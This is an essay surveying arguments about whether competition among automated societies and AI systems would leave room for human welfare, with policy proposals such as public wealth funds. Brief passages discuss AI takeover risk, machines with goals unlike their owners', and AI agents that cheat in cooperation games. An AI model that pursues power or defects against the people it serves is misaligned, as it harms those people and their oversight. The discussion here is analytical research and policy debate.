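Assadi's term "evolutionary future" makes these worries specific enough to debate. It describes a future in which competition has taken the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. The test is to imagine that the most powerful actors could have chosen the course of events before the competition began. The future is evolutionary if the actual result differs greatly and permanently from their choice.

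A compromise that leaves everyone a little dissatisfied does not count as an evolutionary future if the parties might have agreed to it at the start. Competition that someone set up for a purpose, such as an election or a well-regulated market, does not count either. An evolutionary future is not necessarily bad, because something can have value even if nobody chose it.

Assadi describes two ways such a future could become permanent. If technology stops advancing, the practices that suit the final level of technology might persist indefinitely. Alternatively, competition might change what the competitors want. Even if they later stopped competing and chose their future deliberately, they would choose by the values that competition had given them. For example, a society that had treated its people as a cost for centuries might sincerely vote to continue.

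### Three conditions and a lower bound

Assadi names three conditions, any one of which could prevent an evolutionary future.

A world government could ban practices that give an advantage but that nobody wants. It might arise by consent or by conquest. Britain's share of world output rose from about 1% to about 15% with the Industrial Revolution, and Assadi suggests that a similar leap could take a country that starts at 15% to something like 95%. But the government would also have to last, and even a million years is only a small part of the time remaining to life on Earth.

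Strong multilateral coordination would let separate powers restrain themselves by agreement. Assadi's example is the fishing community of Alanya in Turkey, which was at risk of overfishing in the 1970s. The fishers limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along one spot each day. They enforced the system themselves. States have a more mixed record, and they cannot watch one another as easily as fishers who share a harbour can.

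The remaining condition is a strong defensive advantage, which would let a weaker society hold out against a stronger one without unbearable losses. The hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean could live as they liked until farmers had ships that could reach them, no matter how many people farming supported elsewhere. Distance might one day also protect settlements in space. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will put groups of galaxies permanently out of one another's reach.

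These conditions make a chosen future possible without guaranteeing it. A world government could itself neglect people, or lose control of its own officials. Assadi therefore treats the chance that all three conditions are absent as a lower bound on the chance of an evolutionary future:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, if there is no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, if there is neither)

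He offers no estimates. The figures below are invented, to show how the formula works.

| Outlook | No world government | No strong coordination | No strong defensive advantage | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure about everything | 70% | 60% | 50% | 21% |
| Fairly hopeful about everything | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0.8% |
| Almost certain that defence will be strong | 70% | 60% | 2% | 0.8% |

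Assadi concludes that only someone with very confident beliefs about the future could dismiss the possibility. Judging by the middle row, this seems slightly too strong. Someone who gives each protection an 80% chance of working, even supposing the earlier ones have failed, is not especially confident about any of them, yet the bound is below 1%.

The last two figures in each row are hard to estimate because the conditions affect one another. If powerful states have tried to conquer the world and failed, defence is probably strong, which lowers the last figure. If states have failed to agree on anything for centuries because they cannot trust one another, they are unlikely to agree soon. Assadi also notes that the bound does not account for extinction or a seizure of power by AI. With a 10% chance that either comes first, the 21% in the top row falls to about 19%.

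The formula also assumes that a world with none of the three protections is certain to have an evolutionary future. Anyone who accepts the strategy-stealing assumption would disagree, because they think a society with good values could keep up with its rivals even under unlimited competition. If an unprotected world had a 50% chance of avoiding an evolutionary future for this reason, the figure in the top row would be about 10%.

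### Rivals who want growth for its own sake

Alexander's essay groups competitions that leave every competitor worse off with competitions that someone is happy to win. In a July 2025 talk, Carlsmith argued that these are different problems and that only the first is easy to solve, at least in principle.

The races are negative-sum, like the competition between the automating firms. Suppose two groups of settlers are racing for an empty region of space, and each can burn 40% of its resources to go faster. If both do, they divide the region just as they would have if neither had, but each has lost 40% of its resources. Both would therefore welcome a reliable treaty against it. This holds even if one of them is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, a stock example of pointless values in writing on AI, because burning resources leaves it less material for paperclips. Carlsmith is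 optimistic that better technology will help rivals make such agreements, although he grants that this is harder in practice than it sounds.

One group might have power-maximising values, which treat growth and control of resources as ends in themselves. Carlsmith calls such beings "locusts", though by the end of his talk he regretted the word because it made them sound like pests. On reaching a new galaxy, they might burn most of it to travel to the next one 1% faster. Settlers who wanted to live there, or even to make paperclips there, would lose far more than they gained by doing this. Locusts would consider it worthwhile, and a treaty to go slower would offer them nothing they wanted. If they also liked building weapons, their neighbours could not end an arms race by proposing that both sides disarm.

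Carlsmith's distinction is important, but power-maximisers might still accept some agreements. War destroys ships and factories, which they value more than anyone else does. They might accept a border that let them grow faster than a war would, and keep to it for as long as attacking the neighbour would mean heavy losses. But they would have no reason to accept a shared limit on growth, which is the kind of agreement societies would need to spend more on people without falling behind.

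No present-day society has purely power-maximising values. Carlsmith thinks such values could develop gradually, because at each step a society gains some advantage by treating a means as an end. A ministry might pursue growth to pay for pensions, later pursue growth and pensions equally, and eventually see pensions as an obstacle to growth. He mentions that the philosopher Nick Land thinks capitalism is already heading towards the pursuit of power for its own sake.

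An audience member said that differences in values could sometimes favour the good side. Carlsmith agreed that his argument was a little unfair, because he could search all possible values for the ones most likely to win, while real competition might never produce those values. There is also no single scale of competitiveness, since a shark beats a gorilla in the water but loses to it on land.

### Other ways in which good values may be a handicap

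Power-maximisers are the extreme case, and Carlsmith lists several more ordinary reasons why a society with good values might do worse than a rival.

- It may refuse to lie, cheat or steal when its rival has no such scruples.
- The most effective methods may involve suffering, exploitation or tyranny, which it would count as a loss even if it won.
- It may have frail human beings to protect.
- It may spend effort on making sure that its successors share its values, while its rival does not care what its successors want.
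- Its values may be harder to persuade others to adopt.
- It may stop to think. A rival that never asks whether its plan is cruel can start at once, even if it would have been horrified by the answer.

Carlsmith mentions the need to protect people only briefly, but it is the item most relevant to spending on people. Protecting them would take more than food and houses. A society with human members needs breathable air, safe temperatures and protection from disease, and it has to maintain these wherever it builds its factories. Such a society is also easier to harm. An enemy could threaten its cities with a plague or a bomb, while a rival made entirely of machines could spread copies of itself over many sites and treat the loss of any one as an expense. Adding soldiers would not remove this weakness, because the people they protect would be as fragile as before.

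Efforts to keep successors loyal could also slow a society's expansion. A government that sends machines to settle a distant place, or lets them design their own replacements, has to check that they will remain loyal to its people. The checks take time, and the government may send fewer machines to be safe. Colonies have broken away from their founders many times. A founder that didn't mind losing control of its colonies could expand faster, and its values, or its indifference to them, would spread further.

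The evidence that more decent societies have usually won gives only limited reason to doubt this view. Carlsmith points out that it covers roughly the past hundred years and a small number of political systems. We can infer little from it about systems that nobody has tried, and it comes from a period when every country still needed human workers.

### The danger in the cure

If some values have a built-in advantage, a society can protect its own only by preventing the stronger ones from arising or gaining power. Carlsmith suggests that this might require, for example, bans on creating beings with power-maximising values, and enforced limits on reproduction, military strength, technical progress and the settlement of space. He finds these measures frightening and compares them to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him.

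Such control might fail or do harm. It would have to work for a very long time against unforeseen rivals and factions among the controllers themselves. Selection can also happen within a single government, where the departments best at winning budgets grow at the expense of the others. If the controllers tried to prevent all change, they would also prevent people from learning and correcting mistakes, including mistakes about what is worth protecting.

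Assadi has similar fears about world government. He quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who argued that a global totalitarian state might be unusually stable. Its rulers could let the economy and science stagnate without falling behind anyone, and its people could not look to a foreign country to see that life could be better. For a population without economic value, that might be worse than competition. Assadi thinks it may be more promising to promote agreements than a world government.

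He also raises a more awkward doubt. Someone who expects competition to decide the future presumably thinks that leaders have limited power over events, and so should not be very confident that leaders can prevent the outcome by making good decisions. The doubt is weaker if leaders have a great deal of influence now but will lose it later, as Duvenaud fears.

Carlsmith nevertheless concludes that the best futures would require considerable restraint on competition, at least where power-maximising values are concerned. When an audience member said this sounded like what liberal democracies have done with capitalism, he agreed that his answer was a mixture of freedom and control.

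### How bad a competitive world would be

Carlsmith doubts that unlimited competition would end in a universe of mindless machinery, as writers in this tradition often imagine. Power-maximisers would have to build spaceships and outwit one another, so they would probably be highly intelligent and go on learning. Nobody knows what consciousness requires, but if any mind that can model itself and the world is conscious, a world of ruthless competitors would be full of conscious beings. It might also be varied and always changing, like an ecosystem, whereas a world run to a single plan could be monotonous.

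He is more doubtful about other good things. Some people hope that efficient design will bring beauty, as it does in a gazelle, but he doesn't find missiles very beautiful. Competitors might cooperate and even become friends because cooperation benefits them, but that gives them no reason to be kind to the weak. He compares such a world to nature, about which people already disagree, and thinks it could plausibly be bad enough that nobody should simply let it happen.

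The outlook for people is worse than this comparison suggests, because most of the reasons for optimism concern the competitors. A world of brilliant and conscious machines might be valuable in many ways and still have no place for people, who would be among the weak.

Some thinkers would accept, or nearly accept, the outcome of selection. In *This is the Dream Time*, Hanson describes the end of the present age without much alarm. He expects our descendants to see the world clearly, behave in ways that suit it, and look back on us as strange, rich and deluded. He imagines them writing tragedies about people of our time who foresaw the long stable ages ahead, were horrified, and failed to prevent them. On this view, the horror is a product of unusual wealth, and later generations will not share it. Hanson has since come to worry that cultures are drifting away from what helps them survive.

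Land goes further and, in Carlsmith's account, values the growth of intelligence for its own sake and believes that human purposes should not confine a mind's will to think. The Jesuit priest and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin reached a similar but happier conclusion on religious grounds. He saw evolution as a movement towards greater complexity, consciousness and love, ending in a union with God that he called the Omega Point. If he was right, power and goodness eventually converge, and nothing needs protecting from competition.

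Assadi answers this kind of confidence by arguing that success in competition and moral worth are different properties. The two are probably related, since the present world is largely a product of evolution and contains many good things. But it would be strange if they matched perfectly, and the best possible future might be many times better than one that is merely good.

Carlsmith's audience offered a more everyday defence of competition. Firms compete to give people what they want, and AI companies will too, so perhaps competition rewards goodness more than it erodes it. Carlsmith answered that markets respond to what people want in proportion to what they can pay. Two machines with no feelings could trade with each other for ever, one collecting staples and the other paperclips. Markets would keep serving people after full automation only if people still had money to spend.

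## The view that competition can leave room for people

A society that cares about its people could earn money and win territory in the same ways as its harshest rivals, and differ from them only in how it uses the proceeds. If so, caring about people is no handicap, and competition will not eliminate it. Some writers also argue that competition produces cooperation, and with it many of the values people hope to preserve, because groups that cooperate defeat groups that do not. Either claim could be true without the other. A humane society might keep pace with its rivals even if competition led to constant war, and machines might cooperate with one another while ignoring people.

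### Copying a rival's methods

*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) is about people competing with AI systems that do not share their goals. The assumption is that for any strategy such a system could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources could use an equivalent one to gain about as much influence, and could decide later what to use it for.

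Christiano's *Why might the future be good?* (2013) describes two competitors, one that wants to fill the universe with happy people and one that wants to fill it with copies of itself. The first would be foolish to start making people happy while the second spread unchecked. It would do better to gather resources in the same way as its rival, or to organise others to stop the rival's expansion, and to spend its share on happy people afterwards. An observer might see no difference between the two until that spending began.

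The example works because the benevolent competitor can put off being generous until the competition is over, but people who are already alive need food, medicine and housing every year. A country that copied every detail of a rival's strategy would also copy its neglect of the population, and would become generous only afterwards, to whoever remained. The assumption therefore gives more reason to expect humane values to survive than to expect people to be looked after during the competition. Expecting both requires the further premise that a decent life for everyone takes too small a share of an automated economy to slow it much.

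Christiano offered the assumption as a premise for other arguments, not as an established fact. The computer engineer Wei Dai, commenting on the essay, thought it made more sense as a goal. He also doubted that people could match a clever machine's strategy while keeping their own machines under control, because people make mistakes, including failing to understand subtle strategies. Machines that faithfully carry out a government's wishes will do so even when those wishes are mistaken, and may lose to machines that no one restrains.

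Christiano replied that the owner need not choose the strategy. An owner could tell a machine to acquire influence and keep the owner in control of it, and leave the rest to the machine. Duvenaud is alarmed by a similar situation, in which people own something they neither run nor understand. Christiano was particularly worried that people would hand their resources to machines with other goals because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

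### A race to distant galaxies

Carl Shulman (2012), in *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading*, imagines two neighbouring civilisations that start settling an empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people living rich, happy lives. The Locusts, like Carlsmith's, want only to expand as fast as possible. Shulman concludes that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive as the Locusts.

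Shulman expects both civilisations to send out probes that build more probes wherever they land. Each probe has to carry an AI system, maps of the sky and a vast technical library. Instructions to stop expanding one day and start making people happy might add a billionth to this data. Engines, fuel and factories would probably weigh far more than the data, so he suggests that the instructions might slow a probe by only a trillionth. While the Locusts travelled ten billion light years, the Eudaimonians would fall behind by a hundredth of a light year, or about four days' travel at close to the speed of light. Meteorite strikes and other accidents would make more difference.

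In Hanson's model of settlers, a lineage that spent a tenth of its resources on comfort almost vanished from the front within a hundred generations. But if a lineage founded a trillionth fewer colonies each generation, it would have only about a millionth fewer colonies after a million generations.

The argument needs three assumptions about the universe and the settlers.

- Reachable space must be finite. If it went on for ever, even a tiny advantage in speed would eventually let the Locusts surround the Eudaimonians. Shulman points out that the expansion of the universe puts all but the nearest few billion light years out of reach.
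- The instructions must survive billions of years of copying. Shulman expects error-correcting codes to preserve them far better than reproduction preserves genes.
- Settlers must be able to hold what they have settled. If raiding were easy, the Eudaimonians would have to spend heavily on weapons, and might never get round to the happy people.

Hanson commented that the plan could work for a civilisation patient enough to compete as aggressively as everyone else at first, and to enjoy its stars only once they were too far behind the frontier to affect competition there. He added that this would take great foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

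To keep up, the Eudaimonians would also have to burn some star systems for extra speed, as the Locusts do, until there was little left to settle. Their probes carry instructions instead of passengers, whereas a state on Earth has citizens to look after from the start and cannot store them as data until the competition is over.

### Whether selection favours patience

Christiano's 2013 essay also predicts that, if nothing interferes, selection will favour patient values, because people who care more about the future do more to shape it. Suppose two families start with equal fortunes and both earn 5% a year, but one spends 1% of its wealth each year and the other spends 3%. After 200 years the patient family is nearly fifty times as rich. People who care about the distant future may also have more children, or put their political effort into institutions that will last.

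Selfish wishes mostly concern a person's own lifetime, so Christiano expects them to lose influence over the centuries. He thinks people's wishes for the distant future are mostly altruistic and fairly similar after reflection. He bases this largely on academics and intellectuals, who he admits may not be typical.

*Why might the future be good?* attributes the scarcity of patient altruists, even if patience is a great advantage, to the limits of living things. Animals cannot plan centuries ahead, so they evolved drives that make them multiply without planning. Parents cannot pass on their values reliably either, and a charitable foundation slowly takes on the values of the people it hires. Machines might plan further ahead and copy their goals exactly. Christiano's prediction therefore depends on somebody building such machines and giving them decent goals before less scrupulous competitors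 have won. When a commenter pressed him on this, he conceded that values could change in important ways during the transition to machine intelligence. He put the chance that people would manage it at above 50% but below 90%.

*Should we expect the future to be good?*, a reply to Christiano, points out that fanatics can be patient too. It uses the replicator equation from evolutionary game theory, in which a group's share of the population, x, changes at the rate x(f − f̄), where f is the group's rate of spread and f̄ is the population average. In one example, altruists start as 1% of the population with a rate of 1.5, fanatics start as 0.2% with a rate of 1.8, and everyone else has a rate of 1. The altruists' share climbs to just over 20% and then falls, while the fanatics' share keeps rising.

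The figures are arbitrary, and the essay does not predict that fanatics will win. But it also gives a reason to doubt that altruists would beat people who care only about the near future. Someone who worries about distant consequences and is unsure of their own moral judgement may hesitate to do anything drastic, while a ruler who thinks only about the next election can change institutions for generations without meaning to.

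Spending on people faces a more direct problem, because the patient family gets ahead by spending less. If selection favours patience, it favours societies with a high reinvestment share (the fraction of income that goes into new productive capital), whatever they eventually intend to do with the money. Even a society devoted to the happiness of people a thousand years from now might treat its present citizens badly.

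### Cooperation as a competitive advantage

In a December 2025 talk, published as *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), the AI researcher Beren Millidge questioned whether ruthless competition destroys everything except the drive to compete. One of his examples is plankton, which live on sunlight in much the same water and multiply until they run short of resources. There is an enormous variety of them, although on Alexander's reasoning one super-plankton should have displaced all the others long ago.

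Millidge gives several reasons. More of any one ability usually brings diminishing benefits, and an organism with limited energy cannot excel at everything. Each new species also creates openings for others. He emphasizes frequency-dependent selection, in which a trait's advantage depends on how common it is. When one species becomes very common, others gain by exploiting or resisting it, which makes it harder for that species to keep spreading. Millidge compares this to politics, where weaker parties band together against whoever is taking over.

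Variety among plankton suggests that no single kind of society would take over completely. But the plankton still live at the edge of starvation, and a varied world of automated societies might not include any that spent much on people.

Millidge's account of where human values come from is more encouraging. Alexander and Hanson think people can hold their gentler values because they have resources to spare. Millidge thinks spare resources mostly lead to aimless drift, and that hard competition created these values. A group whose members help one another can defeat individuals who fight alone. Affection keeps allies together, and anger makes people punish cheats.

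Cultures then turned these feelings into rules. A rule such as "Do not steal" saves people from calculating each time whether a theft would benefit them. Later generations refined the rules into ideals such as justice, and eventually into moral philosophies. Millidge sees liberalism as a similar social technology that lets people with different beliefs work together, and he notes that liberal societies outcompeted most others in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Competing AI systems might arrive at similar values if they faced similar conditions.

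### Whether the conditions would hold

Cooperation requires roughly equal power, because someone who can defeat everybody else does not need to bargain. Some machines may become far more capable than others, but Millidge points out that being stronger than any single rival falls far short of being stronger than all of them together, so weaker machines can form coalitions. People would be in a worse position, since after full automation they would gain no leverage by going on strike or refusing to fight. Any power they had would come from property, the law, or machines acting on their behalf.

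The number of competitors may matter too. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* names Liam Patell of the research organisation GovAI as the source of the game-theoretic reply to MacInnes, and gives competition between only two states as an example of the conditions the reply needs.

Both sides must also have something to gain from cooperating. People want many different things, so they can usually find a trade that suits both sides. This would be harder for a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips and another whose only goal is to make staplers, although they might merge into one machine that pursued both goals. People would have little to offer either machine if human work were worth less than the trouble of supervising it. Those who owned land or shares could still trade, but only while the machines had a reason to respect ownership.

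Memory matters because it lets people punish a cheat later. Suppose two players get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both cheat, while a player who cheats a cooperator gets 3 and leaves the other with nothing. In a single meeting, cheating scores higher whatever the other player does. Now suppose that after every meeting there is an 80% chance of another, so the players can expect five in all, and that neither will cooperate again with someone who has cheated. A player who always cooperates can expect 10 points, while one who cheats from the start can expect 7, with 3 from the first meeting and 1 from each of the other four. With these scores, cooperation is the better choice whenever the chance of meeting again is above 50%.

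Machines with excellent memories and indefinite lives should be good at sustaining cooperation, because they can remember who cheated and punish them later. But a powerless person could not punish a machine that cheated them, however well both remembered it. A machine might still benefit from a reputation for decency if other powerful machines cared how people were treated.

Cheating must be detectable, and machines might be far better than people at detecting it. Millidge suggests that they could inspect one another's code and internal states, and communicate by sending those states directly. People would be at a disadvantage with machines, because a machine could watch a person closely while the person struggled to tell what the machine was planning. If detection were perfect, machines would also have no need to value honesty, since they could not deceive one another.

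Limited computing power is the least obvious of Millidge's conditions. A rule against stealing is useful to someone who cannot work out the consequences of every possible theft, but a machine that could might do without the rule and cooperate only while that benefited it. A reader of the talk objected that this does not take great intelligence, since ordinary people drop habits as soon as they stop being useful. The reader contrasted such habits with real friendship, in which people care about each other for their own sake. Competition might therefore produce machines that act like friends only while it benefits them, and people would have little to offer them.

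### Experiments with competing AI agents

Researchers have begun to study competition among agents built from language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six models play four games in which everyone does worse if all play selfishly than if all cooperate. One was the two-player game just described. They told each model to maximise its own points, and with no further arrangement, the newer models cheated almost every time.

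The researchers then tried several arrangements that might increase cooperation. In some games the same players met repeatedly, with an 80% chance of another round. In others, players changed partners but could see how each new partner had behaved before. Players could also hand their decisions to a mediator, or sign contracts that paid them for particular actions. Finally, the researchers simulated selection by letting the more successful models become more common over 1,000 steps. The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved, where 0% is what they would earn if everyone cheated and 100% is what they would earn if everyone cooperated.

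| Arrangement | Average over all match-ups | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| New partners, with records of their past behaviour | 32% | not measured |
| The same, with records of those partners' partners too | 23% | not measured |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

Selection increased cooperation when a suitable arrangement was in place, as Millidge would expect, but drove out the most cooperative model when there was none. Reputation, one of his conditions, worked surprisingly badly, and extra information about a partner's past made it work worse. That may be a weakness of these particular models, which are older than the best now available.

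The games also had only two or three players, none of them helpless. Results are less encouraging when groups are larger or power is unequal. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) found that selfish strategies came to dominate groups of 64 in all three of its games. In groups of four, competition between groups partly rescued cooperation in two of the three games. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) gave some agents an earlier turn or greater rights over a shared resource. It found that cooperation did not carry over reliably from equal to unequal power, though its societies had only four agents and lasted twelve rounds.

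Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, studied agents that could not plan. In each run, 20 copies of one language model, with slightly different instructions, answered arithmetic questions for 25 rounds. Every agent began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for each answer, right or wrong. In one market, agents paid a fine of 500 for each wrong answer. In another, there was no fine, but agents paid one unit for each token (a small piece of text) they wrote. The researchers replaced bankrupt agents with altered copies of the most profitable ones and never told the agents about the payments.

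Over ten runs, average accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in the market that fined mistakes. In the market that charged for text, the agents wrote about half as much and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. Accuracy fell, though nobody had rewarded wrong answers, because the model calculates better when it writes out its working, and the market charged for that text. Care for people could disappear in the same way, even if no rival objected to it, if it happened to accompany something that competition punished.

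Charging for text also eliminated most of the variety among the agents. In eight of the ten runs, every agent at the end descended from a single founder. The surviving lineage looks like the super-plankton that Millidge says we do not see in nature, but the agents never interacted, so none could exploit the leader's weaknesses.

These agents faced far harsher pressure than most states do. At the start, the average agent in that market lost about 209 units a round, enough to bankrupt it in the fifth round. Pilgrim and colleagues also deliberately kept the agents ignorant of their situation, so they could not copy a rival or postpone their spending, as Christiano's competitors would. No agent in any of these experiments had a population to support, so we can learn very little from the results about how societies would treat their people.

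### Cooperation that leaves people out

Several readers of Millidge's talk replied that cooperation among the strong need not include the weak. One reader could imagine machines that trusted one another, guarded their reputations and formed loyal coalitions, but saw no reason to think that people would be welcome in them. The same reader wrote that companies already have reputations and keep agreements, yet a world containing only companies would be dead. Another reader pointed to how humans, who cooperate so well with each other, have treated other species.

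Millidge largely agreed. He answered that competition can produce good things, as it did in human evolution, but that the resulting cooperation need not involve humans or match what people now consider good. Better cooperation among machines might even make people's position worse. Evenly matched rivals sometimes seek a weaker group's support, as political parties do with small blocs of voters, but machines that settled their disputes easily would have less need for anyone's support.

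In the talk, Millidge said that he had no good answers for people, only preliminary thoughts. He would like as many AI systems as possible to have decent values, even if those values differ, so that they can band together against the few that do not. People's safety would then depend on what the AI systems valued, and on whether those that cared about people could keep up with the rest, as the strategy-stealing assumption supposes. He also hopes that direct connections between brains and computers will let people take part in the AI systems' society, which might restore some of the equality that cooperation requires. But people who needed the connection to compete would be under the same pressure as the workers in Bostrom's futures to give up whatever parts of themselves did not help them compete.

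## The view that institutions and political choice decide the outcome

People who argue from competition usually start with a pressure, such as rivalry between states, and work out where it must lead. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich object to the comparison with evolution. Some economists and lawyers object more broadly that people have for two hundred years been announcing economic laws that fix how a society shares its wealth, and that the forecasts have kept failing because governments, voters and inventors did something unexpected.

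### Why earlier economic laws failed

*The Rise and Decline of General Laws of Capitalism* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2014) examines famous predictions by David Ricardo and Karl Marx. In 1817, when British land rents were rising fast, Ricardo wrote that landowners would take a growing share of national income. Their share soon began to shrink, and from the 1870s rents fell for sixty years. Marx expected industrial wages to stagnate, or at least to fall as a share of national income. The workers' share had dropped below half by 1870, but it rose to about two-thirds in the twentieth century.

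The third prediction, made by Thomas Piketty in 2014, is that wealth becomes more concentrated when the return on capital, r, exceeds the growth rate of the economy, g, because a fortune growing at 5% a year outpaces an economy growing at 2%. The richest 1% should therefore gain ground where r − g is large. Acemoglu and Robinson looked for this pattern in up to 28 countries, using three measures of r − g. In most of their tests the relationship was the reverse, and none gave statistically significant support to Piketty. They stress that the tests cannot establish causes. They also accept that a higher return on capital probably does increase inequality, but other forces seem to have mattered more.

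Political reform was one of those forces. Britain widened the vote in 1832, and Parliament then set up a factory inspectorate, removed the tariffs that kept bread expensive, and limited women and teenagers in textile mills to ten hours a day. In the United States, a few companies controlled more than 70% of their markets by the end of the 1890s, much as Marx had foreseen. Popular anger led to antitrust laws, the break-up of Standard Oil in 1911 and a federal income tax. But in Mexico, which was under authoritarian rule, inequality kept rising until the revolution of 1910.

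This history is a good reason to distrust anyone who claims to know how automated societies must treat their people, but a weaker reason to expect that they will treat them well. Acemoglu and Robinson attribute the rise in British wages partly to new technology that increased the demand for workers. Full automation would by definition end that demand, so politics would have to raise living standards without help from the labour market.

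### What liberal institutions might do with AI

Goldstein and Salib believe politics could manage the effects of automation. They think Marx identified real dangers but failed to work out how markets and elected governments would respond to them. Nobody in the nineteenth century could have guessed that coal mining jobs would give way to jobs for ultrasound technicians. Our inability to describe the remedies for automation in advance is therefore weak evidence that there won't be any.

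Goldstein and Salib base their forecast mainly on the fact that voters do not want to starve. Earlier inventions ruined particular trades, whose members were usually a minority. Full automation would threaten almost everyone's wages at once, so they expect widespread demand for redistribution. According to *What is Work For?* (2026), standard theories in political economy similarly predict that workers who lose income to technology will demand more public spending and support parties that promise it. Recent polls cited by the Hoover Institution suggest that most American workers already favour some kind of public AI investment fund or dividend.

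Redistribution would also ease Carlsmith's worry that markets will stop serving people who have no money to spend. Goldstein and Salib argue that a government can transfer as much purchasing power to citizens as voters choose, and that firms will then compete to sell to them, even if machines do all the work. This is a good answer as long as the voters' choice is binding. It also covers only one society, and largely leaves open what happens if a neighbour votes to spend the money on factories.

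### Broadly owned capital

If machines earn nearly all the income, people could live on it by owning the machines. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, explain why ownership would matter so much. In their model, output Y depends on physical capital K, which includes computers and robots, and on instructions from people (H) or AI:

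Y = F(K, G(H, AI))

Production needs both capital and instructions. After full automation, AI can supply all the instructions, and copying software costs almost nothing. Machines therefore become the scarce input, and their owners eventually receive nearly all the income. Few people own much capital today. The Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (perfect equality) to 1 (one person has everything), is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for shareholdings.

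Under "universal basic capital", everyone would receive a stake in productive capital. Suppose the population owned 40% of all capital in equal shares and the rest stayed in private hands in the present proportions. Someone with no other property would receive 40% of the average income, and the gap between any two people's incomes would shrink by 40%. A 40% tax on capital income, paid out equally, would in theory have the same effect.

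Growiec and colleagues suspect that the tax would work less well in practice. Owners would have reason to hide profits or move capital abroad, which one state can only partly prevent, and to lobby for payments that grew more slowly than the economy. A payment that began at 10% of average income and never rose would be worth about 0.6% of average income after thirty years of 10% annual growth, whereas a stake in the capital itself would keep pace automatically.

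Citizens' shares would have to be impossible to sell, since otherwise ownership could become concentrated again. Property law would be their main protection, because a government that seized them would alarm every other owner, including rich ones who cared nothing for the citizens. But shares that can't be sold are legally different from ordinary shares, so a government might cancel them and reassure other owners that their own shares were safe.

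*Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) warns that democratic governments may become unstable if workers own little of the capital stock. So far, offers of private shares have been modest. Mint's *Safety net cue* reported that in October 2026 Elon Musk said he intended to give every child in America one share in SpaceX. This would make tens of millions of children shareholders, but one share would not give any of them enough to live on.

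### Public wealth funds

A government could instead hold shares on everyone's behalf and distribute the returns. Alaska already pays residents a yearly dividend from its oil revenues. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a similar national fund, partly financed by AI companies, and suggested moving taxes from payrolls towards capital gains and corporate income, according to The Next Web (2026).

Senator Bernie Sanders went further in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* (2026). His bill would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in shares, on OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and other companies. The government would gain votes and equal representation on each board, and could use them to block harmful decisions. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested that six large companies each give the government 5%. Hill and Menke, in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita* ("The sovereign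 fund the United States needs"), note that President Trump and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, have also proposed funds. Malaysia's prime minister has told two ministries to study the idea. Lowyat.NET's *PM: Govt Exploring AI Wealth Fund For Malaysians* (2026) reports that the government has not yet said where the money would come from.

The table compares two of the American plans with Norway's existing oil fund. The totals for Altman's plan and for Norway come from Hill and Menke, and the total for the Sanders bill comes from The Commons' *What Is the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*.

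| Fund | Total value | Value per resident | Yearly payment per resident at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's plan | $0.8 trillion | about $2,400 | about $120 |
| Sanders bill | $7 trillion | about $21,000 | about $1,000 |
| Norway's oil fund | $2.2 trillion | about $390,000 | about $20,000 |

The fund in the Sanders bill would have to grow about thirtyfold to pay every American $30,000 a year. Full automation might make its companies that valuable, but the choice of companies matters. If Growiec and colleagues are right that income will flow to physical machines, a fund that owned mainly software companies could miss most of it. Altman's list is better in this respect because it includes the chip designer Nvidia and several owners of large data centres. But Hill and Menke criticise his fund because it would eventually spend all its capital. They want a permanent, self-renewing fund like Norway's.

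A wealth fund gives citizens no direct power over the government that controls it. Goldstein and Salib point out that Norway's government depends on democratic consent and on private companies to help extract the oil, and other oil states have treated their people very differently. Equal dividends might themselves offer some protection, because a cut would be obvious and would give every voter the same grievance.

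A government that depended on AI companies' profits might also become reluctant to regulate them. Zuckerman (2026) suggests in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that Anthropic and OpenAI may be seeking insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit.

### Constitutional entitlements

A constitution could promise each citizen a minimum share of the income from capital and make the promise hard to repeal. Goldstein and Salib favour making some rules too hard for ordinary majorities to change, as the US Bill of Rights does, though they do not propose this particular right.

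Courts would have to enforce the promise, but they have no troops or money of their own. They rely on officials and soldiers who may refuse to help a president defy a court ruling, and automating those jobs would remove that check.

A constitutional entitlement might therefore need technical safeguards. The treasury's systems could make the payments without yearly approval. Engineers could design automated police and soldiers to reject orders that a court had ruled unlawful, and several independent bodies could inspect the machines for tampering. Such safeguards have never been tested against a determined government that controlled an automated army, so nobody knows how well they would work. They would probably be much easier to introduce while soldiers were still human and could refuse to help a government that opposed the safeguards.

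### Competition policy

The economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, worries that a few companies will control the mental work that every other business depends on. Once a business had dismissed its staff, its AI supplier could raise prices and take most of the profit. Suppliers could also withdraw their services from a firm, or a whole country, that displeased them. Carvalho compares this to a national strike, but the owners of the machines would hold the power to stop production that workers once used against employers.

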